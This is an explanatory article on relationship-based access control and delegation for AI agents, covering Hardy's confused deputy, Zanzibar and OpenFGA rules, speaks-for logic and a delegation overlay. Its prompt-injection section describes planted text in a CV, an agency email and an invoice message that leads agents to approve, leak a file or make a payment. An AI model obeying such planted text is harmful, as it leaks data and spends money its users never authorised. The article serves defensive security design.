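# Relationship-Based Access Control for AI Agents: User Intent, Delegated Authority and Ambiguous Requests

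## Permissions, delegation and the confused deputy problem

Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) decides who may do what in a computer system by following recorded relationships. For example, if Alice belongs to a team that may read a folder, she may read the documents in that folder. An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose and carry out actions on someone's behalf, such as reading files, sending mail or changing records. Anyone who runs an agent has to determine whom it is acting for at a given moment and what it may access. A graph of relationships between users, agents and objects is a natural way to decide both, but users' requests are often ambiguous, as when someone asks for "the launch plan" and the company has two.

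### Principals, objects and the access matrix

People often confuse authentication, which establishes who is making a request, with authorization, which determines whether that requester may do what the request asks. If Alice logs in with her password and the system then refuses to open Bob's salary file, she has passed authentication but failed authorization. When the requester is an agent, its identity is even less of a guide to what it should be allowed to do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) observes that a system can know which agent sent a request and still not know whether the agent may carry it out for a given person or task.

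The usual word for the requester is "principal". *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity that receives authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. Users, agents and services can all be principals. An object is whatever needs protecting, such as a file, a mailbox or a customer record. Software has long counted as a possible requester. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), a US government standards document, allows for a "non-person entity" as the requester, but adds that a computer must in general perform every operation on behalf of some person or organization authorized to perform it. An agent with one user meets that condition easily, but if it has two, someone has to specify which user it is acting for.

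Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard is now called the enforcement point, the component that intercepts an action and allows it only if a check succeeds. Two of their design principles matter a great deal for agents. Complete mediation requires the guard to check every access to every object, and to distrust remembered answers that may be out of date because authority has changed. Least privilege requires every program and every user to work with the smallest set of privileges that the job needs, so that an accident or error does limited damage. Their example was the military rule of "need-to-know". Earlier in the paper, they use an airline to show why users need different authority, and that example also fits the principle. A reservation agent can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names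 he can supply, but the airline might not want him to print out a list of reservations.

In the abstract, the guard consults a table, which Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, called the access matrix. Each row stands for a domain (roughly, a context in which a program runs, with its own powers), each column stands for an object, and each cell holds a set of permitted kinds of access. A request by domain d to read object x succeeds only if "read" is in A[d, x], the cell where row d meets column x. Lampson also marked some entries with a "copy flag". In the paper's worked example, the first domain owns a file and has let two others read it, but only one of the two has the flag and may pass its read access on to a third party. Without the flag, Lampson wrote, nothing stops "an undebugged subordinate domain from wantonly giving away access". The same concern arises when one AI agent briefs another.

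Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems store it by column or by row. A column stored with its object is an access control list, which records who may use the object and how. A row stored with its domain is a list of capabilities, which records everything a program in that domain may use.

### Four ways of writing permissions down

Filling in an access matrix cell by cell is impractical for a large company. Role-based access control made central administration practical by attaching permissions to job functions and assigning people to those functions, so that a Manager can access one set of objects and an Analyst another. It works poorly when decisions depend on several facts at once, such as a person's location and training, because administrators end up creating a narrow role for every combination. Hu and colleagues call this "role explosion". Agents present the same problem.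 In Surapani and colleagues' example, a "support assistant" role covers permissions that ought to vary with the customer and the state of the ticket.

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) replaces fixed roles with rules about the attributes of the requester, the object, the action and the circumstances. If a rule lets nurse practitioners in cardiology view heart patients' records, a new nurse practitioner in the department gets access without anyone editing each record's access list.

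Relationship-based access control decides who can access an object using relationship tuples, which are recorded facts of the form "this subject has this relation to this object". For example, Bob can view a document because he owns the folder that contains it, regardless of his job title.

A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and permits its holder to act on it. Saltzer and Schroeder compared it to a ticket, which a guard can check without looking up the holder.

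These methods can be combined freely, and Surapani and colleagues expect agent systems to use all four. The choice between them matters a lot when one party acts for another, as the next story shows.

### Hardy's compiler

Delegation means that one principal lets another use some of its authority, under stated limits. People delegated long before AI agents existed, every time they ran a program that worked on their files. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what can go wrong, using a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

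1. A compiler (a program that translates source code into something the machine can run) lived in a directory called SYSX. Any customer could run it, and could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
2. The staff wanted statistics on which language features customers used, so they had the compiler record them in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To make that possible they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.
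3. The company's billing information, (SYSX)BILL, was in the same directory.
4. A customer came to know that name and typed it in as the destination for the debugging output.
5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had a home files license, and opened it.
6. Debugging output overwrote the billing file, and the company lost the information.

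Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found a problem with each. The compiler can't refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, because customers have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't refuse every name in SYSX, because someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output there, and the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmer wrote the code. A special rule for the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when somebody later added the license for an unrelated purpose.

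Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources". The customer's authority let it write what the customer asked for, and the license let it write statistics. It could not indicate which one it was using for a given request. So the compiler used the license's authority to open a file the customer had named, and the operating system never checked whether the customer could have opened that file alone. A confused deputy is a program that holds authority from several parties and uses one party's authority for another's request.

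Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats", so that the compiler could open the debugging file under the customer's authority. The request for (SYSX)BILL would then fail. But some programs soon needed more than two hats, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and permit its use. The customer would have to give the compiler a capability to write to the output file, and a customer without access to the billing file would have no such capability to give. Hardy wasn't neutral, since he was senior architect at Key Logic, which had its own capability-based operating system, but his account of the problem doesn't depend on his solution. Proposals for AI agents have adapted both approaches.

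### Alice, Bob and two people called Alex

An AI agent can be in the same position as the compiler. Alice and Bob have both delegated authority to a shared assistant called Planner. Alice tells it, "Send Alex the launch plan." She deals with both Alex Reed, a colleague, and Alex Moss, who works at an outside agency. There are also two launch plans. Planner passes the task of sending mail to a second agent, Mailer.

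| | plan-v3 | plan-board |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | may view | may not view |
| Bob | may view | may view |
| Planner, if it pools both delegations | may view | may view |

The problem first appears in the bottom row. Suppose Alice and Bob have each let Planner view whatever they can view themselves, and Planner searches for "launch plan" using all its permissions. It finds both files. If plan-board is the more recent, Planner may well choose it and so use Bob's authority to fulfill Alice's request. Hardy's compiler made the same mistake, but here nobody has tried to exploit the program, and Alice may not even know that plan-board exists.

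Alice's request raises a second problem, which Hardy's story does not contain. Hardy's customer typed an exact file name, but Alice used an object reference, meaning words in a request that stand for an object, and her words fit more than one. They therefore need resolution, the step that maps them to the identifier of one particular file or person. Suppose Planner uses only Alice's permissions, which rules out plan-board and leaves plan-v3. Alice meant Alex Reed, but Planner picks Alex Moss. If Alice may send that file to either of them, every check succeeds, even with a perfect access matrix, and a draft plan goes to an outside agency. This is a wrong-object action, the right kind of action carried out on an object (here, a recipient) that the user did not mean.

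The table covers only viewing. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) stress that access to a document need not include authority to send it, so sending plan-v3 outside the company requires a separate permission.

### What changes when the deputy is a language model

Hardy's compiler ran the same code for every customer, so a patient engineer could have listed every place where it opened a file and worked out which authority belonged to each. Zhou and Zhang write that programmers of conventional software fix in advance which component calls which, and keep that logic apart from untrusted data. An agent assembles its steps at run time from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read, so no one can list them beforehand. To handle Alice's five words, Planner might look up Alex in a contact list, read last week's mail to see which plan people have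 been discussing, and open an attachment to compare versions. Alice could not have known about any of these steps when she delegated to Planner, and each one brings in more text.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants text in material that a language model will read, so that the model treats the text as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it. Engineers fixed a similar weakness in database software by submitting queries in a way that keeps data from running as a command. David C doubts that language models will get an equivalent fix, because they only predict what comes next in a run of text, with no built-in distinction between instructions and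 data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

In the running example, the planted text might be a line at the bottom of a message from the agency, saying that the board version should go to the following address. Planner has Bob's authority to read plan-board and a route to outgoing mail through Mailer. The sender has neither and does not need them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarizes the situation: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Surapani and colleagues list three differences from Hardy's case. An AI agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Its authority comes through a chain of people, operators and other agents. The hostile request is buried in a document or an email, whereas Hardy's customer had to type a file name into the slot provided for it.

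Training reduces this weakness but may not eliminate it. Surapani and colleagues accept that training measurably lowers the rate at which models propose unauthorized actions. But in June, Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of the software-security organization OWASP still regarded prompt injection as an "unresolved problem". In November, Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection of attacks may be the same attack repeated many times.

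The enforcement point has to sit outside the language model. A prompt instruction such as "never share board documents" may work nearly always, but it only influences what the model proposes and cannot block an action. Surapani and colleagues' rule is that the model proposes an action and a separate component decides whether to allow it. Placing that component is difficult. Close to the model, it has access to the task and the conversation, but an agent can bypass it by calling a tool through another path. Close to the resource, it is hard to bypass but has little context. For example, a mail server receives Mailer's credential, an attachment and an address, but nothing to show that Alice asked for anything. In either position, the component cannot observe which Alex she meant.

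David C passes on a much blunter rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Planner could then read the agency's message safely, since the agency has no access to either plan. But Planner could not send Alice's file afterwards, even if she had good reason to ask, unless a part of the system that had not read the message took over. Rules like this make an agent safer but less useful, and how much less depends on how often real work involves reading what strangers write.

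### Four questions about one request

Alice typed the request, but Bob's delegation is still in force, and a credential that identifies only Planner doesn't show which of them Planner is acting for. The system needs a record of the requesting user, the person whose request the agent is currently carrying out. That record has to come from a source other than the model's interpretation of the conversation.

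Permissions can help identify which objects Alice means by ruling out plan-board, but they can't settle which of two people she means when she may write to both. Other information can help, and Zhou and Zhang usefully distinguish evidence of who the recipient is from the power to approve the disclosure. A trusted directory may supply that evidence without gaining that power. A message reading "I'm the Alex she means" deserves less weight than the directory, and it can't approve the disclosure either.

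For this job, Mailer needs only one file and one address. Letting it use everything Planner has is convenient, but Surapani and colleagues show the risk with an example. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but the original task's read-only limit is lost in the handoff. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The handoff should have included the grant, which is the set of actions on particular objects that the delegation permits. In this case, the grant did not include making payments.

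Alice may change her mind while the agents are still working. Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem in 1975, using the example of a user who is reading a file when the owner withdraws access. Letting the reader finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realized that the file is sensitive, but cutting the reader off at once may wreck legitimate work. Agents lengthen the time between the permission check and the action. Planner may have finished its part while Mailer still holds a queued message, so a check made when Alice first spoke is out of date by the time the message is sent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that a change of permission in the middle of a task must interrupt the agents working on it. That requires a way to find them all and to reach Mailer before it sends the message.

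## How a relationship graph decides who may do what

Relationship-based access control began with social networking sites, where people want to share a photo album with friends, or with friends of friends, and job titles don't identify those people. Carrie Gates called for access control "based on interpersonal relationships" in *Access Control Requirements for Web 2.0 Security and Privacy*, a paper for an IEEE workshop in May 2007. In *Relationship-Based Access Control*, Fong (2011) credits Gates with coining the term and presents a formal model intended for uses well beyond social sites, such as medical records.

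In Fong's model, a network is a set of people joined by directed edges of several kinds, such as parent or physician. Every resource has one owner. A policy is a function that takes the owner, the person requesting access and the network, and returns yes or no. Fong prefers relationships to roles because relationships can be chained. Since a role describes only one person, a policy can do little more with roles than combine them using "and", "or" and "not". Relationships connect two people, so a policy can follow one friend edge and then another to reach a friend of a friend. An album owner who grants access to friends of friends lets her friends decide who sees the album, because they choose their own friends.

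Fong writes policies as formulas that start at the owner and follow edges outward. The formula a is true if the person requesting access is the owner. The formula ⟨i⟩φ is true if an edge of type i leads from the owner to someone for whom φ is true. So ⟨spouse⟩a admits the owner's spouse, and ⟨parent⟩⟨parent⟩a admits the owner's grandparents. In Fong's medical case study, a patient's consent adds an edge of type gp from the patient to a general practitioner, and ⟨gp⟩a then gives that doctor access to the patient's records.

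Edges in this model run only between people. Google's permission system, Zanzibar, also connects people to objects and objects to each other, so that access to a folder can carry over to the documents inside it. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) reports that hundreds of Google services use the system, including Calendar, Drive and YouTube. The system stored more than two trillion relationship tuples and handled more than ten million queries a second on over 10,000 servers. At the busiest point of a sample week, half of ordinary checks, which can use data more than ten seconds old, took no more than about 3 milliseconds, 95% took no more than 11, and 99.9% took no more than 93. Checks that need fresher data are slower. Speed matters because a single search in Drive may require tens to hundreds of checks before any results appear.

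Others have since built systems on the same design, including OpenFGA, an open-source system that ordinary companies run. According to its *Documentation Index*, Read AI uses OpenFGA to handle 5,200 requests a second over more than five billion tuples, and 99% of the requests finish within 20 milliseconds.

### Tuples, relations and usersets

Zanzibar's notation for a relationship tuple puts the object first, so `folder:launch#viewer@alice` records that Alice is a viewer of the launch folder. The word before the colon is the object's type, such as folder, document or team, and engineers define which relations each type can have. Some relations, like viewer, describe access, while others, like parent, which links a document to its folder, affect access only when a rule uses them. The subject is often a person but can also be an AI agent, as OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization* explains. The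 tuples form the authorization graph, in which subjects and objects are nodes and each tuple is an edge.

A userset is the set of all subjects that have a given relation to a given object. For example, `team:launch#member` is everyone in the launch team. A userset can take the subject's place in a tuple, so `folder:launch#viewer@team:launch#member` lets the whole team view the folder. When someone joins the team, an administrator adds one membership tuple and doesn't need to change the folder's tuples. A team can also contain another team, because a userset can be the subject of a membership tuple.

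A check then comes down to membership of a set. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, define it in one line, which in slightly rearranged notation is:

Check(u, r, o) is true exactly when u ∈ Users(r, o)

Here Users(r, o) is the userset of everyone with relation r to object o. The system must work out that set, or enough of it to tell whether u belongs.

### Six rules for building a userset

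Zanzibar lets engineers define one relation in terms of others, using what Pang and colleagues call userset rewrites. For example, a single rule can make every editor of a document a viewer too. Without such rules, the system would need an extra tuple for every document, and any change of policy would mean rewriting them all. The table gives the six basic rules in the more readable notation of OpenFGA's *Configuration Language*.

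| Rule | Example | Who is in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | `viewer: [user]` | everyone whom a stored tuple makes a viewer |
| Computed | `viewer: editor` | everyone who is an editor of the same document |
| X from Y | `viewer: viewer from parent` | everyone who may view the document's parent folder |
| Union | `viewer: [user] or editor` | everyone in at least one of the two sets |
| Intersection | `viewer: authorized_user and editor` | everyone in both sets |
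| Exclusion | `viewer: [user] but not blocked` | everyone in the first set who is not in the second |

The square brackets list the types of subject that a tuple may name. If a relation has no brackets, nobody can receive it directly. In one of OpenFGA's examples, `can_rename: editor` gives every editor permission to rename, and an administrator can't grant that permission separately. The line `can_share: writer` in OpenFGA's sample model uses the same technique to separate sharing from viewing.

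"X from Y" lets documents inherit permissions from folders. The system finds whatever object has relation Y to the document, then includes everyone who has relation X to that object. A folder's viewers may also come from the folder above it, so the rule covers a hierarchy of any depth with one tuple per level. Pang and colleagues added it partly so that services such as Google Cloud could change how permissions pass down a hierarchy without updating large numbers of tuples.

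Exclusion ("but not") needs more care than the other five rules because a tuple missing from the blocked list can give access to someone who should be blocked. In a model that uses only the other five, losing a tuple can never grant access.

### One check by hand

Suppose the company keeps plan-v3 in a launch folder and plan-board in a board folder. An engineer has written this model:

```
type user

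type team
  relations
    define member: [user, team#member]

type folder
  relations
    define viewer: [user, team#member]

type document
  relations
    define parent: [folder]
    define editor: [user]
    define viewer: [user] or editor or viewer from parent
```

The graph contains six tuples:

| | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user:alice | member | team:launch |
| 2 | user:bob | member | team:launch |
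| 3 | team:launch#member | viewer | folder:launch |
| 4 | folder:launch | parent | document:plan-v3 |
| 5 | user:bob | viewer | folder:board |
| 6 | folder:board | parent | document:plan-board |

No tuple mentions both Alice and plan-v3, so the system has to derive her access. For a document d in a folder f, the last line of the model means:

Users(viewer, d) = Direct(viewer, d) ∪ Users(editor, d) ∪ Users(viewer, f)

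To check whether Alice may view plan-v3, the system searches as follows.

1. It looks for a tuple that makes Alice a viewer of plan-v3 directly, and finds none.
2. It looks for editors of plan-v3. There are none.
3. It looks for the document's parent. Tuple 4 leads to the launch folder, so Alice may view plan-v3 if she is in Users(viewer, folder:launch).
4. It looks for viewers of that folder. Tuple 3 gives the userset `team:launch#member`, so Alice may view the folder if she is in Users(member, team:launch).
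5. It finds tuple 1, which makes Alice a member of the team. She may therefore view the folder and, through the folder, plan-v3. The check returns true.

The same search for plan-board leads to the board folder, where the only viewer is Bob. The system runs out of tuples to follow, so the check returns false. Alice has no access because no path connects her to plan-board, not because a tuple forbids it.

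Zanzibar evaluates the branches at the same time and, once one branch settles the result, cancels the rest.

### Facts that arrive with the query

Some facts are awkward to store as relationships. OpenFGA's announcement of conditional tuples gives the time of day, an IP address and the maximum amount of a bank transfer as examples. A condition is a test attached to a tuple, and the system runs it during the check. In OpenFGA's example, a tuple makes Anne a viewer of a document for ten minutes. The tuple stores the grant's start time and duration, and each query supplies the current time. After ten minutes the check fails, even though the tuple is still there. Conditions cover some of what attribute-based rules do, but they only switch an edge on or off for a given check. Ibrahim and Li point out that conditions don't extend the algebra of usersets.

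A contextual tuple is a complete tuple that a program sends with a query. The system treats it as if it were stored, then discards it. OpenFGA's *Contextual Tuples* suggests using them for group memberships that a company already keeps in its login system, which avoids copying them into the graph. They also help when a user belongs to several organizations but has logged in to only one, since the query can supply just that membership. A query can carry up to 100 contextual tuples.

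OpenFGA resolves conflicts between stored and supplied facts differently for conditions and contextual tuples. In a condition, the stored value overrides the supplied one, so a program can't extend Anne's ten minutes to a year by sending a longer duration. But a contextual tuple overrides a stored tuple with the same subject, relation and object, even if their conditions differ. A program that is free to add contextual tuples could therefore replace Anne's expired grant with a fresh one. It could also send a false time to an ordinary condition. The component that supplies these facts needs to be as trustworthy as the graph itself, so it can't be a language model that reads strangers' mail.

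### Listing what a subject may see

A check returns yes or no for one subject and one object. Programs often need the reverse query, which returns every object of a given type that a subject may see. OpenFGA calls this query ListObjects, and Auth0's *Inside OpenFGA's Improved ListObjects Algorithm* (2026) describes it as an enumeration. With the six tuples above, ListObjects returns plan-v3 for Alice and both plans for Bob.

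Listing the objects a user can access is usually harder than checking access to one. A check can often stop at the first path that grants access, but a list has to include every object that any path leads to. By default, OpenFGA stops listing after 3 seconds or 1,000 results and returns what it has found. An incomplete list is safe in the sense that it leaves out permitted documents but doesn't add forbidden ones. However, a program can't assume the user lacks access to a missing document, and if the user meant that document, the program may choose another. According to OpenFGA, the compliance-automation company Openlane replaced slow list queries by fetching more records than it needed from its own database and then checking them in batches.

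Two other queries help people inspect the graph. Read returns stored tuples without applying any rules, so a Read for viewers of plan-v3 returns nothing, even though Alice and Bob may both view it. Expand applies the rules and returns a tree of users and usersets. An engineer can call Expand again on each userset in the tree to trace why Alice has access.

### What the rules can't express, and what they cost

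Fong and Siahaan (2011) showed in *Relationship-Based Access Control Policies and Their Policy Languages* that Fong's earlier policy language cannot express some policies. One such policy lets strangers see an album if they have at least two friends in common with its owner. The obvious formula states the friend-of-a-friend condition twice, but a single common friend satisfies both conditions, and no other formula in the language works either. The language also cannot express a policy that requires two people to belong to a circle in which everyone knows everyone else. Fong and Siahaan added two features that make both policies expressible, and proved that the extended language can express a whole class of policies that depend only on how two people are connected, not on who they are.

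The six userset rules have a similar gap, because none of them can count the members of a set. Intersecting the set of directors with itself returns the same set, so it cannot express a requirement that any two directors approve a document before its release. A company can store each approval as a tuple, but another program will have to count the approvals.

Deep and wide graphs also take time to search. Checking a policy in Fong's language takes essentially as long as a depth-first search, and the policy limits how deep the search can go. Nested groups have no such limit. Pang and colleagues found that following links one at a time was too slow for groups with many layers or many subgroups, so they built an index called Leopard. For each group, it stores every group nested inside at any depth, and for each user, the groups that the user belongs to directly. Suppose the launch team is inside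 a product group, which is inside a staff group. To check whether Alice is on the staff, Leopard intersects the groups inside the staff group with the groups she belongs to directly. The launch team is in both lists, so she is on the staff. Half of these lookups took less than 150 microseconds. But adding a single tuple to the graph can require tens of thousands of updates to the index.

Depth alone is a poor measure of how much work a search takes. Nix, in *OpenFGA's Move to Weighted Graph Resolution*, explains that OpenFGA used to guard against demanding searches with a fixed limit of 25 levels, although a shallow recursive graph can take more work than a long, straight one. OpenFGA is now moving to a method that, when an engineer saves a model, estimates how much work each part will take. Searches then try the paths that need less work first.

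Exclusion is hardest to handle when a rule also refers back to itself. Suppose a group's members include the members of other groups, except for anyone on a blocked list, and the blocked list can also contain groups. Membership then depends on who is blocked, which depends in turn on who is a member. Nix writes that OpenFGA can't resolve such cycles deterministically and will reject these models once it retires the old method. The remedy is to compute membership without the exclusion, then define a separate relation, `allowed_member`, that removes the blocked people.

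Queries about whole groups can also fail. If a program checks whether all the owners of a contract may view a report, and the viewing rule contains "but not", OpenFGA returns an error rather than testing every owner to be sure that none is on the excluded list. The same check works for one named person, which is all that a request from Alice requires.

### Standing facts and particular requests

The graph stores standing facts about who is related to what, and programs consult it far more often than the facts change. In the sample week that Pang and colleagues report, Zanzibar handled up to 4.2 million checks but only about 25,000 writes a second.

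The relationship graph doesn't record why anyone made a request, and a basic check takes only a subject, a relation and an object. Suppose Alice opens plan-v3 to prepare for a meeting. Later, a program running under her name opens the same file because of a line planted in an email. Both checks are for `user:alice`, `viewer` and `document:plan-v3`, and both return true. A check also needs exact identifiers, so the names in a request have to be resolved to identifiers first.

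Fong's model partly accounts for the circumstances of a request. It keeps relationships in separate contexts, arranged as a tree. In the medical case study, a national records system is at the top, with institutions below it, then individual cases, and then treatments. A relationship recorded in one context applies in that context and all those below it. A physician who treats a patient in one case and gives an expert opinion in another can therefore have different access in each. When the system removes a case, it also removes the relationships recorded there. But every access request must specify its context, and the model doesn't check that the context is correct, so another part of the system has to establish which case the physician is working on.

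## Which user is the agent acting for?

When Planner opens a launch plan, the file server has to apply somebody's permissions, which may be Alice's, Bob's or Planner's own. Only Bob may view plan-board, so Planner can view it only if the server applies Bob's permissions.

### Acting as Alice, for Alice, or as Planner

In impersonation, an agent uses a person's login or token, and the server applies all of that person's permissions. In delegation, the request identifies both the agent and the person, and the agent gets only the permissions the person has delegated to it. An agent can also act in its own right, using permissions granted to it directly.

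| | Identity on the request | Permissions that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Alice | everything Alice may do |
| Delegation | Planner, acting for Alice | what Alice has delegated to Planner |
| Own right | Planner | what an administrator has granted to Planner |

Impersonation is the easiest to set up, because existing software needs no changes. But *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper, warns that logs often don't distinguish an agent's actions from the user's own. If Planner sent plan-v3 to the wrong Alex, the company's records would show that Alice had sent it. OpenFGA cautions that acting "on behalf of" a user is not the same as acting "as" the user, and advises giving each agent its own identity, which a company can revoke without locking out the user.

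Giving an agent its own permissions works well when it has an ongoing job. In OpenFGA's *Modeling Agents as Principals*, one tuple makes an agent called triage-bot a member of a project. The agent can then read the project and its issues, but can't edit or delete them, regardless of who is using it. A second tuple can assign the agent to a single issue, which lets it edit that issue.

Trouble starts if triage-bot also answers questions from people outside the project. It can then become a confused deputy, which *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) expresses as a formula. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of requester and target. The agent makes the error if it opens a target when

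(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R

In the paper's example, an employee asks the agent for everyone's salary, and the agent can open the HR database because it needs that access for administrative work. The test is simple but requires knowing which user started the task.

Even an agent's own permissions come from somebody. Bucci and Lu argue in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that an automated system can exercise only the authority that some principal has granted. They also say an investigator should be able to trace an action back through the delegations to that principal.

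### The logic of "speaks for"

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) develops a logic that makes these differences exact. Its basic statements have the form "A says s", where A is a principal and s might be a request such as "read plan-v3". A speaks for B, written A ⇒ B, if everything A says counts as though B had said it. For example, Alice's encryption key speaks for Alice, and each member of a team may speak for the team.

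A principal can appoint another to speak for it by saying so. If Alice says "Planner ⇒ Alice" (Planner speaks for Alice), every request from Planner counts as hers. This is impersonation, which Lampson and colleagues recommend only if you trust the recipient as much as you trust yourself.

For delegation, they introduce two compound principals. The first, B|A, is "B quoting A", which says s whenever B says that A says s. Quoting proves nothing about A, since B could be mistaken or lying. The other is "B for A", meaning B acting on behalf of A, who has delegated to B. One axiom connects them:

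A ∧ B|A ⇒ B for A

If A says something and B, quoting A, says it too, it counts as a statement by "B for A". A short derivation shows how Alice's delegation to Planner takes effect.

1. Alice delegates: Alice says (Planner|Alice ⇒ Planner for Alice).
2. Planner accepts by repeating the statement while quoting her: Planner|Alice says (Planner|Alice ⇒ Planner for Alice).
3. Both have now said it, so (Alice ∧ Planner|Alice) says (Planner|Alice ⇒ Planner for Alice).
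4. By the axiom, Alice ∧ Planner|Alice speaks for "Planner for Alice".
5. A principal that speaks for X can appoint others to speak for X. So the appointment in step 3 is valid, and Planner|Alice ⇒ Planner for Alice.

From then on, when Planner quotes Alice as asking to read plan-v3, the guard treats the request as coming from "Planner for Alice". By accepting in step 2, Planner adds its own authority to Alice's, and Lampson and colleagues didn't want a program to do that by accident. Hardy's compiler combined two sources of authority without such a step.

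The guard compares a compound principal with an access list part by part. If plan-v3's list contains "Planner for launch-team", then "Planner for Alice" matches, because Alice speaks for the team. If plan-board's list contains only "Planner for Bob", the guard refuses "Planner for Alice", because Alice doesn't speak for Bob. Bob's delegation to Planner is still in force, but it doesn't change the result. An entry for Alice alone doesn't match "Planner for Alice", so somebody has to add entries for agents acting on people's behalf, which makes access lists longer.

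The logic also relies on Planner to quote the right person. Planner may quote either Alice or Bob, since both have delegated to it. If it quotes Bob while working on Alice's request, the guard receives a valid request from "Planner for Bob". So the software that received Alice's message after she logged in, rather than the language model, should attach her name.

### Delegation as edges in a graph

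Relationship graphs can record delegations too. In *Overlaying Governance* (June 2026), Ibrahim and Li add delegations to an existing OpenFGA model without changing its rules for people. The addition, which they call an overlay, introduces agents, sessions and scopes.

A `delegatee` edge links a user to an agent that may act for that user, and it can carry a condition, such as an expiry time. Agents can also have `delegatee` edges to other agents, but these edges never point to a person. To find every agent that may act for Alice, the system follows the edges outward from her.

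A session represents a running instance of an agent. A scope, in their sense, is an area of work such as a project or a department, and each folder belongs to one. Scopes can nest, so a session in a department's scope also covers the projects inside it. An agent may view a folder f if it belongs to both of these sets:

AgentViewers(f) = InScope(f) ∩ Delegated(f)

InScope(f) contains every agent with an active session in a scope that covers folder f. Delegated(f) contains every agent that a delegation chain connects to a person who may view the folder. In Ibrahim and Li's example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent has a session in the engineering scope. The agent may view an engineering folder that Bob may view, but only until the hour ends or somebody removes the session from the scope.

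Ibrahim and Li prove a soundness theorem about this rule. If agent a has permission r on object o, then there is a human u for whom all of the following hold:

- u has permission r on o under the company's original rules.
- An unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from u to a.
- a has an active session in a scope that covers o.

The short proof relies on agents being a new type of principal, which means the original rules can't have given one any access. An agent with access must therefore be in both InScope and Delegated. Membership of InScope implies the third condition, and membership of Delegated implies the first two, by an induction that follows permissions up through the parent folders. As a corollary, the agent loses access once no human satisfies all the conditions. Ibrahim and Li also prove that the overlay leaves every person's own permissions unchanged.

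They then measured how much the overlay slows OpenFGA down, using 13 synthetic data sets modeled on Google Drive and Slack. The largest had 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 tuples, about 20,000 of them from the overlay. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds in every case, at most about a third longer than without the overlay. Mean check time rose more, to as much as 2.2 times the baseline, so a minority of checks became much slower.

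Some of the slowdown with the overlay may come from writes, which made up one in five operations in those runs, while the baseline runs contained only checks. The delegation chains were also short, with at most two agents after the first. Still, the results suggest that a company could run these checks while a user waits.

### The published rule with two users

The rule runs into difficulty when two people delegate to the same agent. Suppose Alice and Bob have both delegated to Planner, and the company has put the launch folder and the board folder in one scope, called product. When Alice makes her request, Planner starts a session, s1, in that scope. The overlay adds these tuples to the graph:

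| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| agent:planner | delegatee | user:alice |
| agent:planner | delegatee | user:bob |
| agent:planner | actor | session:s1 |
| session:s1 | holder | scope:product |
| scope:product | in_scope | folder:launch |
| scope:product | in_scope | folder:board |

Planner now tries to open plan-board, which is in the board folder.

1. The board folder belongs to the product scope, where Planner has an active session. Planner is in scope.
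2. Bob may view the board folder, and he has delegated to Planner. Planner is in the delegated set.
3. Planner is in both sets, so the check returns true.

Planner's session exists because of Alice, but its permission comes from Bob. The theorem still holds, with Bob as the authorized human. It simply guarantees less than Alice's request requires. Writing q for the requesting user, the difference is:

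- **Guaranteed:** some user u may view o and has delegated to a.
- **Required:** q may view o and has delegated to a.

If only one person has delegated to an agent, the two statements are equivalent. If several people share the agent, one statement can be true while the other is false, and the agent becomes a confused deputy.

In Ibrahim and Li's published definitions, the session type records only the agent, and the runtime check takes an agent, a permission and an object. They describe a session as an agent acting under "a specific delegation", which suggests a link to one user, but nothing in the paper ties a session or a check to the requesting user. Software built on these definitions could add that link.

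Giving the board folder its own scope helps only some of the time. Planner's session for Alice would no longer cover plan-board. But if Bob asks Planner for help with the board papers, Planner starts a session in the board scope. The rule puts agents rather than sessions in scope, so Planner is then in scope for plan-board even when it works for Alice. Her request would fail before Bob's session starts and succeed while it is open, an error that testing easily misses.

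A shared agent also complicates auditing. Ibrahim and Li want people to be able to trace an agent's actions to the person who delegated them. For plan-v3, both Alice and Bob satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the graph alone can't show which of them Planner was working for.

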